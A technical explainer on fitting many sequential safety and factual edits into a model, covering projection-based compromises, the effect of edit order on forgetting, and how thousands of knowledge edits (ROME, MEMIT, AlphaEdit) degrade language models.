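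In 2001 Alvaro De Pierro conjectured that small steps lead to a definite least-squares point for all convex sets that have one. Baillon and colleagues proved this in 2013 under a mild geometric condition that always holds for two sets. Cominetti, Roshchina and Williamson showed in *A Counterexample to De Pierro's Conjecture* (2018) that the conjecture can fail for three sets. Their sets are two vertical line segments and a solid shape with a zigzag edge, and the least-squares points form another vertical segment. Each step size has exactly one cycle. As the steps shrink, the cycle tightens but keeps moving up and down near the least-squares segment instead of approaching one point on it.

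Baillon and colleagues proved that if the cycles stay within a bounded region, they shrink and come close to the set of least-squares points, so the total violation in the counterexample still approaches its minimum. But two small step sizes can lead to quite different models, which may differ in behaviour that the edits don't cover.

Small steps can also make the model drift forever when the sets that satisfy the edits are unbounded. In an example based on one in the 2013 paper, three edits require y = −2, y = 1, and xy ≥ 1 with x positive. Full steps settle into a cycle, but steps of half size or less make x grow without limit. The midpoint between the two lines is at y = −0.5, below the entire third set, so increasing x always reduces the sum of squared distances to the three sets.

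Like other partial edits, the newest edit takes effect slowly. With λ = 0.1, 90% of its gap remains after the first application. Even after many passes, the model may satisfy none of the constraints, as happens at (0.25, 0.25), so a vendor should finish the passes on a spare copy and check the result before releasing it.

### Limiting the training on each edit

Short training runs can have a similar effect to partial projections. In *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, Jung, Cho and Yun (2025) train a linear classifier on several tasks in a fixed cycle, taking the same small number of gradient steps, K, on each task instead of training to convergence. The tasks can be jointly non-separable, meaning no single linear classifier gets every example right, even if each task is solvable alone.

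In that case, the total loss over all tasks has a single minimum, and Jung and colleagues prove that the cyclic training approaches it. The learning rate must be small, and for J planned passes it must shrink roughly like ln J / (KJ). Apart from a term that fades exponentially, the squared distance to the minimum is then at most proportional to

V ln²J / J²,

where V measures how strongly the individual tasks pull in different directions at the joint minimum. Going from 100 to 1,000 passes reduces this bound by a factor of about 44. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, so applying it to fine-tuning a language model is an inference.

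The joint minimum can be a poor result for safety. Suppose 900 training examples require the model to answer a question about the maximum dose of a painkiller, and 100 examples with identical wording require it to refuse because the person asking plans an overdose. If a positive score means "answer", the logistic loss that Jung and colleagues use is

900 ln(1 + e⁻ˢ) + 100 ln(1 + eˢ),

which is smallest at s = ln 9, or about 2.2. This corresponds to a 90% probability of answering. A classifier that acts on the sign of the score answers all 1,000 questions, so the refusal edit fails completely. If the developer gives each refusal example more than nine times the weight of an answer example, the classifier refuses all 1,000 instead. The loss has a well-defined minimum either way, but the number and weight of the examples determine which requirement the classifier violates.

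### Averaging the corrections

A developer can also calculate every edit's projection from the same model and move to their average, so the order of the edits no longer matters. From (0.5, 0.5), the projections onto the three lines are (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), which average to (0.33, 0.33). The next average is (0.28, 0.28), and each further round cuts the remaining distance to (0.25, 0.25) by two thirds. Patrick Combettes proved in 1994 that this method converges to a least-squares compromise for convex sets if one of them is bounded.

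Baillon and colleagues (2011) give a variant that keeps a separate copy of the model for each edit. In every round, each copy moves to the average of the other copies, projected onto the set of models that satisfy its own edit. In the three-line example, the copies approach (0.25, 0), (0, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and the average of these points is the least-squares compromise.

Averaging can be slow even when the edits are compatible. If 100 edits are at right angles to one another, a single ordinary pass satisfies them all. An equal average applies only 1% of each correction per round, so an urgent safety edit would hardly change the model at first, and reducing every gap to 1% of its original size would take about 460 rounds.

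The compromise spreads the violation over several constraints. This is reasonable for noisy measurements, where every equation is slightly wrong, but not for requirements with a threshold. If the vendor can accept a distance of at most 0.1 from each line, the compromise fails all three edits, even though it has the lowest possible sum of squares.

Giving the most important edit more weight brings the compromise closer to satisfying it, but the edit still doesn't hold exactly. With a weight of 0.8 on edit A and 0.1 on each of the others, the compromise moves to (0.32, 0.04), which is 0.04 units from satisfying edit A instead of 0.25.

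### Tolerances and hard constraints

Widening the constraints can make incompatible edits compatible. Censor and Zaknoon describe methods that replace each exact equation with a strip around it. In the three-line example, the strips first share a point when each extends about 0.29 units on either side of its line. With any wider strips, ordinary passes can approach a joint solution. Wider strips also weaken the guarantees. A model that must score at least 1 to refuse reliably may not be safe at 0.71, but if 0.7 is enough and the developer set the target at 1 to leave a margin, the lower score is acceptable.

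If the vendor can't weaken every requirement, it can rank them. Combettes and Bondon (1999) divide constraints into hard ones, which the solution must satisfy, and soft ones, whose total violation it should minimise. One of their methods repeats the update

x ← P_hard((1 − γ)x + γ Σ wᵢPᵢ(x)).

It moves part of the way, set by γ, towards the weighted average of the projections onto the soft constraints, then projects the result onto the set where all the hard constraints hold. The choice of hard constraints greatly affects the result:

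| Hard edits | Resulting model | Distance from the soft edits | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.33, 0) | B: 0.33, C: 0.47 | 0.33 |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | A: 0.5, B: 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B | (0, 0) | C: 0.71 | 0.5 |
| A and C | (1, 0) | B: 1 | 1 |

This method requires that all the hard edits can be satisfied together, so it can't help if the vendor declares all three hard. Censor and Zaknoon warn that projecting onto several hard constraints at once can also be difficult. For a neural network, it could mean refitting the model on all the hard edits together in every round.

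Hard constraints don't limit how badly the model can violate the soft ones. If refusing overdose questions is hard and answering dosage questions is soft, the model may refuse to tell a parent how much of a painkiller is safe for a child. That refusal could also cause harm, so the vendor has to decide which failure is worse before it ranks the edits.

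## Choosing the order of edits

When a vendor applies each edit to a linear model only once, a bad order can break almost every earlier edit even if all the edits are compatible. A random order prevents this on average. Fixing the largest error first often works better than a random order in experiments, but it can fail badly if the vendor never repeats an edit.

### Runs of similar edits

Evron and colleagues (2022) showed that one pass over compatible tasks can cause almost complete forgetting. Their measure of forgetting is at most 1, and they construct k tasks for which it is at least 1 − c/√k, where c is a constant. Each task is similar to the one before, so every projection is short and the model barely gets closer to the joint solution. Most of the tasks are also close to each other and nearly orthogonal to the last one, so a model that satisfies the last task has a large error on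 most of the others.

Two parameters are enough to show the effect. Suppose each of 100 edits requires the model to lie on a line through the origin, which is the joint solution. The first 80 lines are almost horizontal. Each of the other 20 is 4.5 degrees steeper than the one before, so the last is vertical. The first edit leaves the model one unit from the origin, and the next 79 barely move it. Each of the last 20 edits multiplies the distance by cos 4.5°, or 0.997, so the model ends on the vertical line, 0.94 units from the origin and from each of the 80 nearly horizontal lines. Forgetting is 0.79. With 10,000 edits, where the lines for the last 220 or so turn gradually to the vertical, forgetting reaches 0.98.

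No single edit in this run looks harmful. Each correction is less than 0.08 units long, and each edit passes its own test when the vendor applies it.

Reversing the list reduces forgetting from 0.79 to 0.09, although the model ends just as far from the origin. It now finishes on the horizontal line, close to most of the other constraints. Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) use the same geometry in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* to explain Li and Hiratani's proposal to arrange tasks from the least to the most typical, where a typical task is one that resembles many of the others.

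Safety edits prompted by incidents may well arrive in runs like this, though this is an inference. People who find a way around a model's refusals often share it, so a vendor may spend a month fixing variants of one trick. If the attacks then gradually shift to another subject, each fix resembles the one before, but the last has little in common with the first. Most streams of edits probably also contain sudden jumps between unrelated subjects, which bring a linear model closer to the joint solution.

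### Random order

Shuffling the 100 edits almost always removes the problem. In about 96% of shuffles, the vertical line comes directly before or after one of the 80 horizontal ones. Those two edits take the model almost to the origin, and the remaining edits barely move it because the origin satisfies them all. In most of the other shuffles, a steep line that comes directly before or after a shallow one has much the same effect.

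A shuffle applies every edit exactly once. Many theorems instead assume independent draws, where each step picks any edit from the full list, including those already applied. A hundred draws from a list of 100 edits apply only about 63 different ones, but repeats are rare if the list is very long. Incidents that arrive independently from one unchanging source are like draws from a very long list. A vendor that applies edits in the order such incidents arrive therefore meets the assumption without shuffling, though a run of related incidents would violate it.

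Evron and colleagues proved the earliest guarantee in this line of work in 2022. They showed that expected forgetting after k independent draws is at most 9(d − r)/k, where d is the number of parameters and r is the average number of independent equations per task. This bound grows with the size of the model, so for a model with billions of parameters it is of little use until the vendor has made billions of edits.

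In April 2025, Evron and colleagues proved a rate of 1/k^(1/4) that doesn't depend on the number of parameters. It holds for both independent draws and a single shuffled pass, and it was the first proof that a random order prevents lasting forgetting in long sequences even without repetition. That July, *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Attia, Schliserman and colleagues) improved the rate to 1/√k in both settings.

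The next improvements cover only independent draws. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) proved a rate of 1/k^(3/4) in April. Two months later, *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) improved this to 1/k. No better general rate is possible, because with copies of a suitable pair of tasks, forgetting shrinks no faster than 1/k even in random order. In October, *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) gave a simpler proof of the 1/k rate for exact linear constraints. It also proved the rate, up to logarithmic factors, for all convex constraints, including thresholds such as a minimum refusal score.

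The table gives the guaranteed expected error after k full edits, ignoring constants:

| Result | Kind of random order | Rate | 100 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evron and colleagues, April 2025 | Single shuffle or independent draws | 1/k^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| Attia and colleagues, July 2025 | Single shuffle or independent draws | 1/√k | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Dereziński and Dong, April 2026 | Independent draws | 1/k^(3/4) | 0.03 | 0.001 |
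| Dereziński and Dong, June 2026 | Independent draws | 1/k | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Schliserman and Koren, October 2026, convex constraints | Independent draws | (1 + ln k)²/k | 0.31 | 0.01 |

The constants matter for a stack of realistic length. The constant in Tsipory and colleagues' 1/√k bound is 13, so the bound is 1.3 for 100 edits, which is useless because the error can't exceed 1, and 0.13 for 10,000 edits. The June 2026 result has a constant of 3, so after 100 draws the expected squared error, averaged over the whole list, is at most about 0.03. For general convex constraints, Schliserman and Koren's constant is 129, and their bound on forgetting isn't useful until the stack has more than 30,000 edits.

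Google's AI model Gemini Deep Think suggested the approach for the June 2026 proof, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro completed the argument. The proof compares a run of k + 1 random edits with the k + 1 shorter runs that each leave out one of them. Because the edits are drawn independently, each shorter run is statistically the same as an ordinary run of k edits, so the expected progress from the last edit equals the average difference that leaving out one edit makes. Dereziński and Dong show that these differences add up to at most three times the squared starting distance, so their average is at most 3/(k + 1) times that squared distance. By Pythagoras, the progress from an edit is the square of its correction size, so small expected progress means that the model already nearly satisfies a randomly chosen edit.

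Leaving one edit out of a shuffled list gives another shuffled list, so a similar argument may work for a single shuffled pass. But Dereziński and Dong (2026) and Schliserman and Koren (2026) state their results only for independent draws. The best rate in the table for a single shuffle is still 1/√k.

Smaller steps give better guarantees for shuffled lists. Attia and colleagues prove a guarantee close to 1/k for one shuffled pass if each edit closes only part of its gap. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Large-Step Last-Iterate Convergence of Random-Reshuffling Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend this to repeated passes, with the list reshuffled before each pass. Their theorem also covers incompatible edits, for which the model approaches the least-squares compromise up to an error that depends on the step size. But for one pass over 100 edits, the theorem applies only if each edit closes no more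 than about 0.02% of its gap. Larger steps may work just as well in practice.

Another option is to average the parameters of every version of the model, including the original. Dereziński and Dong prove that the average has an expected error of at most 1/(k + 1) after k independent draws. As with averaged corrections, though, an urgent fix would have little effect at first.

### Largest error first

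In a greedy order, the developer chooses each edit based on the current model. Tsipory and colleagues study two greedy rules. Under the maximum-distance rule, the developer applies the edit that needs the largest correction, while under the maximum-residual rule, the developer applies the one with the largest error, which is easier to measure than the size of the correction.

Pythagoras explains the appeal of large corrections. For compatible linear edits,

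(new distance to the joint solution)² = (old distance)² − (correction size)²,

so the largest available correction brings the model as close to the joint solution as one edit can. It also tends to put dissimilar edits next to each other.

The two painkiller edits with similar keys give a small example. With the weights at zero, the model already satisfies the refusal edit, so the answer edit has the larger error. If the answer edit is made first, forgetting is 0.20, as found earlier. If the refusal edit is made first, it changes nothing. The answer edit then raises the overdose output to 0.8, and forgetting is 0.32.

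Tsipory and colleagues tested greedy orders on 50 random regression tasks with 100 parameters. Both rules reduced the average error faster than a random order. Greedy orders also did better on 50 image-classification tasks, in which they trained a linear classifier on the features of a pretrained network. The maximum-residual rule worked equally well when they estimated the errors from only 1% of the data. A developer could therefore choose the next edit by running a few test prompts for each remaining edit, which takes much less compute than training.

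The maximum-distance rule also has a proven error bound when each task leaves the model free to move in only one direction, as a line does in a plane. After one pass over T tasks, the average error is at most 1/(eT), which is about 0.004 for 100 tasks.

In general, though, a single greedy pass can fail. For any T of at least 29, Tsipory and colleagues construct T compatible tasks for which both greedy rules leave an average error of at least

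1/8 − 1/(4(T + 1)).

This is 0.12 for 100 tasks and approaches 0.125 as the list grows, whereas the expected error of a random order approaches zero. In this construction, following the greedy rules slowly raises the error over the whole list. Even with ordinary random data, single-pass greedy orders slow down near the end, probably because they have already used up the most dissimilar tasks.

Repetition prevents this failure. If the developer chooses from the whole list every time, including edits already made, the error after k edits under the maximum-distance rule is at most a constant times 1/k^(1/3). Ignoring the constant, that is 0.22 after 100 edits and 0.05 after 10,000. These guarantees are weaker than the best ones for random order. In the experiments, repetition made greedy orders faster for regression but didn't always help for classification.

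Tsipory and colleagues also propose a hybrid, which starts with a greedy order and switches to a random one when the corrections fall below a threshold. With a suitable threshold, it keeps the guarantees of a single shuffle. In their experiments, it did better than a random order but worse than a greedy one.

The maximum-residual rule resembles a safety team's common-sense practice of fixing the worst violation first, but the rule ranks violations by the size of the model's error, while the team ranks them by the harm they could cause. If a model narrowly fails to refuse a request for a poison but misses a requirement about tone by a wide margin, the rule would fix the tone first.

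The common-sense order, which fixes the most dangerous problem first, also has a drawback if the vendor applies each edit only once. Every later edit can disturb that first fix, while the last and perhaps least important edit holds exactly. The vendor can avoid this by fixing the most dangerous problem immediately and then applying that edit again at the end of the list.

### Editing, unlearning and compression in both orders

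Kolbeinsson and colleagues ran the main early experiment on the order of changes to language models. Their 2024 study covers 417 combinations of ten methods for factual editing, unlearning and compression. Compression reduces the computing resources a model needs, either by pruning (setting some weights to zero) or by quantisation (storing weights with fewer bits). The main experiments use Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion parameters. The editing results are averages over ten batches of 50 facts. The unlearning methods try to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity.

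The researchers apply each pair of methods in both orders and compare the results with two metrics. If s₁ and s₂ are the scores for the two orders, on a scale from 0 to 1, then at fixed settings

order-free error = 1 − max(s₁, s₂)

order sensitivity = |s₁ − s₂|.

Order-free error measures how far the better order falls short of a perfect score. The paper's printed formula uses a minimum, but its text describes a maximum, and only a maximum fits the results. For example, LoRA editing combined with gradient ascent has an order-free error of 0 and an order sensitivity of 1, so one order must have scored 1 and the other 0. With a minimum, the error would have been 1.

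The two metrics together give the score for each order. The table shows how often the factual edits succeeded for some of the pairs:

| Editing method | Other method | Better order | Worse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Wanda (pruning) | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuning | GPTQ (quantisation) | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| LoRA | Gradient ascent (unlearning) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning | Gradient difference (unlearning) | 0.99 | 0.32 |
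| MEMIT | Gradient difference (unlearning) | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| MEMIT | RMU (unlearning) | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Gradient ascent trains the model to make the targeted text less likely. Gradient difference adds a retain loss on unrelated data. RMU scrambles the model's activations on the targeted text. When the researchers combined RMU with any of the three editing methods, order hardly mattered. They suggest that editing and unlearning can coexist partly because the edited facts have little to do with the hazardous material. Nearly orthogonal constraints would behave the same way, but the experiment didn't measure angles. Gradient difference was far more sensitive to order with the same facts and hazardous material, so the method matters as well as the subject.

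Whether it was better to edit before or after compression depended on the method. Factual edits generally survived better when the researchers pruned the model first. With quantisation, it was better to edit before GPTQ but after AWQ. Unlearning usually worked better before compression. A vendor that needs unlearning, pruning and factual edits might therefore try them in that order, although these results for pairs don't guarantee that the full sequence works.

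Much of this would not show up on a test of general ability. For MEMIT and Wanda, both orders gave the same score to two decimal places on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but edit success differed by 0.24. A vendor comparing the two versions only on MMLU would have no reason to prefer either.

Combinations that include unlearning showed similar trends in two other models, Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B, but the results for combining editing with compression varied more. The study mostly combines two different kinds of change, so it doesn't show how order affects a hundred safety edits of the same kind.

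### Reordering a real stack

Shuffling the edits takes almost no extra work, but it requires a backlog, and urgent fixes can't wait for one. A vendor can instead release each fix as soon as it is ready, keep the original model and the data for every edit, and periodically reapply the whole list to the original model in random order. The order in which problems were discovered then affects only the releases between these rebuilds. Unlearning requests may rule this out, since the data may have been deleted and starting again from the original model brings back whatever earlier requests removed.

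A more deliberate alternative is to alternate between dissimilar edits. With ROME, the overlap between keys measures similarity directly. For other methods, the vendor can sort the edits by subject and alternate between subjects, or follow the maximum-residual rule and next apply the edit with the largest current error. A single greedy pass can fail, so switching to a random order once the corrections become small is safer.

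Keeping similar edits together does have one advantage for a vendor that releases the model after every fix. Tsipory and colleagues point out that training on one task can reduce the error on a similar task before the model has trained on it. A fix for one trick may therefore already block part of the next variant, though this order may also undo some older fixes.

If the vendor can repeat edits, it should usually avoid a fixed cycle. For 100 compatible linear edits, the June 2026 bound guarantees an expected average error of at most 1% after 300 random draws, the equivalent of three passes. For some stacks, a fixed cycle can need more than 15,000 edits to reach the same error. Evron and colleagues found that random order reduced forgetting faster on 128 tasks built to be hard for a fixed cycle.

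Applying all the edits as one batch makes their order irrelevant, but the vendor then needs the data for every edit at once. The vendor can also batch only some of the edits.

Batching edits whose keys are at right angles has no benefit. Batching helps most when edits have similar keys but different targets, such as the two painkiller edits, which settle slowly when the vendor applies them one at a time.

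## What thousands of factual edits do to a language model

Thousands of edits usually damage a language model slowly at first and then suddenly. The best evidence comes from factual edits, because researchers have applied far more of them to a single model than they have safety edits. *HoReN* (2026), for example, includes runs of 50,000 factual edits on one model.

Factual edits are easy to collect and to score automatically because each has a short prompt and one correct answer. A safety edit has to cover many kinds of request and allows many acceptable replies. The most common dataset of factual edits, CounterFact, contains 21,919 false statements to edit into a model, such as a wrong ending for "Porto is a twin city of". Another dataset, ZsRE, has questions with short answers. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, the editing method ROME changed the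 model's answers to ZsRE questions, but about 70% of the time the model didn't give the new answer when the same fact appeared as a sentence to complete.

Edited facts are mostly unrelated to one another, whereas safety edits often concern similar requests. Safety edits may therefore interfere with one another more than factual edits do if the requests need different replies, or less if they all need a refusal. This makes results for factual edits only a rough guide to safety edits.

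Most experiments count an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. A broken model passes this test about half the time by chance. In *DeltaEdit*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025) also used a stricter test, which requires the new answer to be the model's most likely answer. After 3,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B, 50% of cases passed the first test and none passed the stricter one.

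### Gradual decline and sudden failure

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* tested ROME on four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact edits, using GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and the larger GPT-J. At first nearly every new edit succeeded, but the model slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at four language tasks. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model forget almost all earlier edits and fail the language tasks, and later edits began to fail too. With MEMIT, GPT-J lasted about 1,400 edits before this kind of collapse.

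The paper calls an edit that breaks the model a disabling edit. ROME's disabling edits moved the edited layer about 400 times as far as a normal edit and broke even a fresh model, so these collapses didn't depend on earlier edits. But the edit that triggered MEMIT's collapse didn't break a fresh model.

Gupta and colleagues, who traced ROME's disabling edits to the mismatched keys in its code, made 5,000 consecutive edits to GPT-J with the original code and with a repaired version. The repair raised the share of successful edits from 62% to 98%, and an overall score that also covers paraphrases and neighbouring facts from 57.5 to 80.2. It prevented the sudden collapse, but the edits still damaged the model gradually. With the repaired code, the model preferred the original answer for 81% of neighbouring facts after one edit, but for only 60% after 5,000.

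Later that year, *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested general ability and safety after increasing numbers of edits. ROME reduced Llama 2 7B's score on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, from 0.46 to 0.27 after 50 edits and to almost zero after 100. The drop may be partly due to the fault in ROME's code. With MEMIT, the score was still 0.44 after 100 edits but was zero after 500. After 10,000 edits, models edited with ROME, MEMIT or PMET (a close relative of MEMIT) answered every input with an empty string or random characters.

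The results varied widely between models. PMET hardly changed Llama 2's MMLU score over 1,000 edits, but Mistral 7B's score fell from 0.62 after 10 edits to zero after 20. A stable score may mean that the edits didn't last. MEND, which uses a second network to calculate each weight change, left Llama 2's score intact after 1,000 edits, but in the earlier experiments on GPT-J, previous edits were lost almost immediately.

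Li and colleagues measured safety with TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common false beliefs, and ToxiGen, which tests whether it recognises hateful text. After 100 MEMIT edits to the chat version of Llama 2, the MMLU score had fallen only slightly, from 0.452 to 0.449, but the TruthfulQA score had fallen from 0.302 to 0.247. Unrelated factual edits can therefore harm safety-related behaviour before a problem shows up on a test of general ability.

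ToxiGen scores sometimes rose as models broke. After 100 ROME edits, the base Llama 2 model scored 0.50, up from 0.43, although its MMLU score was almost zero. ToxiGen questions have two possible answers, and many broken models scored exactly 0.433 or 0.567. These scores add up to 1, which suggests that each model was giving the same answer every time. Neither benchmark tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

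Newer methods often withstand more edits, but no single number marks the limit. One such method is AlphaEdit, which protects the outputs for a chosen set of keys. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to make CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, and the model's general ability collapsed completely after 8,000 edits. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) reports that after 10,000 edits to a Llama model, made one at a time, AlphaEdit's scores for new and unrelated facts were all zero. Making 10,000 edits in batches of 100 takes only 100 weight updates, which may explain much of the difference. A vendor that releases 100 safety fixes separately also makes 100 updates.

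A model can score perfectly on its edits even when its general performance has collapsed. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) covers five pairings of a model and an editing method. After 1,000 edits, three scored no better than chance on MMLU, including AlphaEdit on a Qwen model and MEMIT on Mistral, although edit success was still 100% and neighbouring facts looked normal.

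### Growing weights and overtrained targets

Several groups have found that the norm of an edited weight matrix, a measure of its overall size, keeps growing as edits accumulate. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025), the norm always increased under each of four editing methods, while the norms of the unedited layers stayed constant.

Li and Chu (2025), in *AdaEdit*, measured this growth in Llama 2 7B, the model that Li and colleagues had tested on MMLU. The table combines results from these two separate experiments, so the match between them is approximate.

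| Edits | ROME: norm | ROME: MMLU | MEMIT: norm | MEMIT: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117 | 0.46 | 117 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 118 | 0.46 | 117 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 143 | 0.27 | 118 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 269 | 0.001 | 122 | 0.44 |
| 500 | – | – | 6,307 | 0 |
| 1,000 | – | – | 9,291 | 0 |

*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) explains how large weights could harm unrelated abilities. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, which the model uses to choose the next word. In Llama 3 8B, 10,000 MEMIT edits increased the norms of the edited matrices more than tenfold. The edited layers then contributed 85% of the combined size of all the layers' outputs, so information from the other layers had much less influence on the total. AlphaEdit only doubled the norms, and one edited layer's share rose from 1% to 7%.

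They also found that the editing methods overtrain their targets, because the search for each target continues after the new answer is already the most likely. Before editing, Llama 3 gave correct answers an average probability of 0.49 on facts it knew. After an edit, it gave the new answer a probability of 0.77 with MEMIT and 0.99 with EMMET, the exact batch method. More extreme targets probably require larger weight changes, which would link overtraining to the growing norms.

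### Damage to the dominant singular directions

Zhang and colleagues argue that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size. They split each weight matrix W into simple parts with the singular value decomposition:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part of a matrix's singular value decomposition measures how much of the input lies along one direction, vᵢ, multiplies that amount by the singular value σᵢ, and outputs the result along another direction, uᵢ. The dominant parts are those with the largest singular values. When the researchers rebuilt Llama 3's matrices from only the largest parts, whose singular values made up 5% of the total, the model kept about 63% of its performance on a set of language tasks.

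These dominant parts were also the most fragile. The researchers sorted the parts into ten groups by singular value and randomly changed one group at a time, by the same overall amount. Changes to the top two groups sharply reduced performance, while changes to the bottom three had little effect.

They then made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds of 100. Performance held up in the early rounds, fell quickly after round 10 and was almost gone by round 20. Individual dominant directions gradually rotated until they were nearly at right angles to where they began. However, the similarity of the whole dominant part of the matrix would be a poor early warning, because it dropped sharply only after about round 15, when performance was already falling.

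*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes almost the opposite explanation. It examines the directions in which a model's activations normally vary very little. A small edit can cause a change there that is large relative to the usual variation, and repeated edits add to it. Both explanations may be right, since one concerns weights and the other concerns activations.

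### Wrongly activated edits

Cao and colleagues studied how edits disturb one another's outputs. A single edit adds αβᵀ to the weight matrix, where β determines which inputs activate the edit and α is the change it makes to the output. The edit therefore shifts the output for an input with key k by (k·β)α. With ROME, k·β is the overlap p that Hu and colleagues computed for pairs of subjects.

They define the noise affecting an edit with key k as

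‖(sum of all the edits' shifts for k)‖² − ‖(this edit's own shift for k)‖².

Two other edits add a lot of noise if k wrongly activates both and they shift the output in similar directions. In GPT2-XL and Llama 3, edit success declined as the average noise rose, then dropped sharply once the noise passed a certain level. AlphaEdit caused much less wrong activation than MEMIT in GPT2-XL, but its success still declined in long runs.

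The measure can miss interference because it compares only the lengths of the shifts. In the two-key example, the second edit cuts the first edit's output from 1 to 0.36, which gives a noise of −0.87 even though the first edit no longer holds.

Li and Chu found that much of each update may be unnecessary. When they made 500 MEMIT edits and kept only 20% of the entries in each weight change, editing performance didn't drop and sometimes improved. This suggests that the discarded entries mostly interfered with other edits.

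### Rising loss on preserved knowledge

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LyapLock*, tracked how far a model's outputs drift on knowledge that the edits should leave alone. If the columns of K₀ are sampled keys for that knowledge and the columns of V₀ are the original outputs, the preservation loss is

‖WK₀ − V₀‖².

With existing methods, this loss rose steadily over 10,000 edits to Llama 3. After 2,000 edits, the models edited with most methods scored close to zero on nearly all of six language tasks, and by 10,000 edits this was true for every method. MEMIT includes a preservation term in every update, but the term only penalizes damage and doesn't limit the total.

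### Tests that remove a supposed cause

Each of these groups also changed an editing method to reduce the cause it had proposed. The table shows their results for CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B. The baseline is MEMIT in every comparison except the one for noise, which uses AlphaEdit and the stricter measure of success.

| Supposed cause | Change to the method | Edits | Edit success | General ability |
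|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtrained targets (Gupta and colleagues) | Stop the search once the new answer is the most likely | 10,000 | 50% → 66% | Declines later |
| Growing weights (Gupta and colleagues) | Penalise distance from the original weights | 10,000 | 50% → 86% | Lasts much longer |
| Damaged singular directions (Zhang and colleagues) | Remove the part of each update that affects them | 10,000 | 62% → 96% | Mostly preserved |
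| Noise (Cao and colleagues) | Keep new output changes nearly at right angles to old ones | 3,000 | 77% → 94% | Close to original |
| Preservation loss (Wang and colleagues) | Give old knowledge more weight when the loss is too high | 10,000 | 49% → 95% | Stable, even after 20,000 |

The damage shrank in every case, so each proposed cause probably plays some part. But most of these changes affect more than one cause. In GPT-J, 10,000 unprotected MEMIT edits increased the norm of one matrix from 106 to 20,947. When Zhang and colleagues protected the dominant directions, the norm reached only 163, so their result could come from smaller weights as well as from undamaged directions. Wang and colleagues also made each update account for all earlier edits, which could improve edit success even without a limit on the preservation loss.

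Growing weights can't fully explain the collapse in general ability, which also happened in Llama 3 when AlphaEdit only doubled the weight norms. Gupta and colleagues found that penalizing weight growth helped AlphaEdit and EMMET less than it helped MEMIT. Even with MEMIT, the penalty alone left Llama 3's writing as repetitive as before, and the text improved only when they also stopped the search early.

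The evidence for noise is also mixed. Cao and colleagues designed a method to reduce noise. In GPT2-XL, it lowered noise only modestly but improved edit success considerably, so it may also help in some other way.

Zhang and colleagues made random changes of equal size to different singular directions. Their results are the clearest evidence that direction matters independently of size, although a random change is not the same as an edit.

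None of the methods in the table prevented all the damage. Before editing, Llama 3 preferred the original answer for 90% of neighbouring facts. After 10,000 edits with the modified methods, the share was between 50% and 69%.

### What projection theory explains

The gradual decline is close to what projection theory predicts. Edits with similar keys interfere with each other, an effect measured in a language model as wrong activation. Applying each edit only once leaves no opportunity to repair the damage.

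If the original matrix W₀ maps K₀ to V₀, the preservation loss equals ‖(W − W₀)K₀‖², the squared distance from the original model in the norm that ROME uses. We expect the loss to rise as the stack grows, because each new edit can move the nearest joint solution further away. When similar keys have different targets, that solution can also require very large weights.

Sudden collapse is harder to explain. If all the edits are compatible and their constraints are convex and fixed, neither full nor partial projections move the model farther from any joint solution. By the triangle inequality, the edited model's distance from the original is at most twice the distance from the original to the nearest joint solution. The weights could grow enormously only if every joint solution were very far from the original model.

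A shortage of parameters is unlikely to explain the damage. Each row of the edited matrix in Llama 2 7B has 11,008 weights, so 500 edits with generic keys should be compatible, yet 500 MEMIT edits destroyed the model. The experiments also suggest that good solutions exist much closer to the original weights. In GPT-J, the protected edits that left the matrix norm at 163 succeeded for 98% of the 10,000 facts. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that methods equivalent to making all the edits in one batch kept general ability and fairly stable norms after 10,000 edits. These solutions were judged by the model's answers and may not satisfy every constraint exactly, but they show that editing that many facts doesn't require enormous weights.

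The growth of the weight norm in Llama 2 suggests that individual edits made larger changes to the weights over time. The first 100 MEMIT edits raised the norm from 116.6 to 121.7. If their combined change was at right angles to the original weights, its size was √(121.7² − 116.6²), or about 35. Li and Chu measured a norm of 6,307 after 500 edits, but it would have been only about 210 if every later group of 100 had moved the weights equally far in the same direction.

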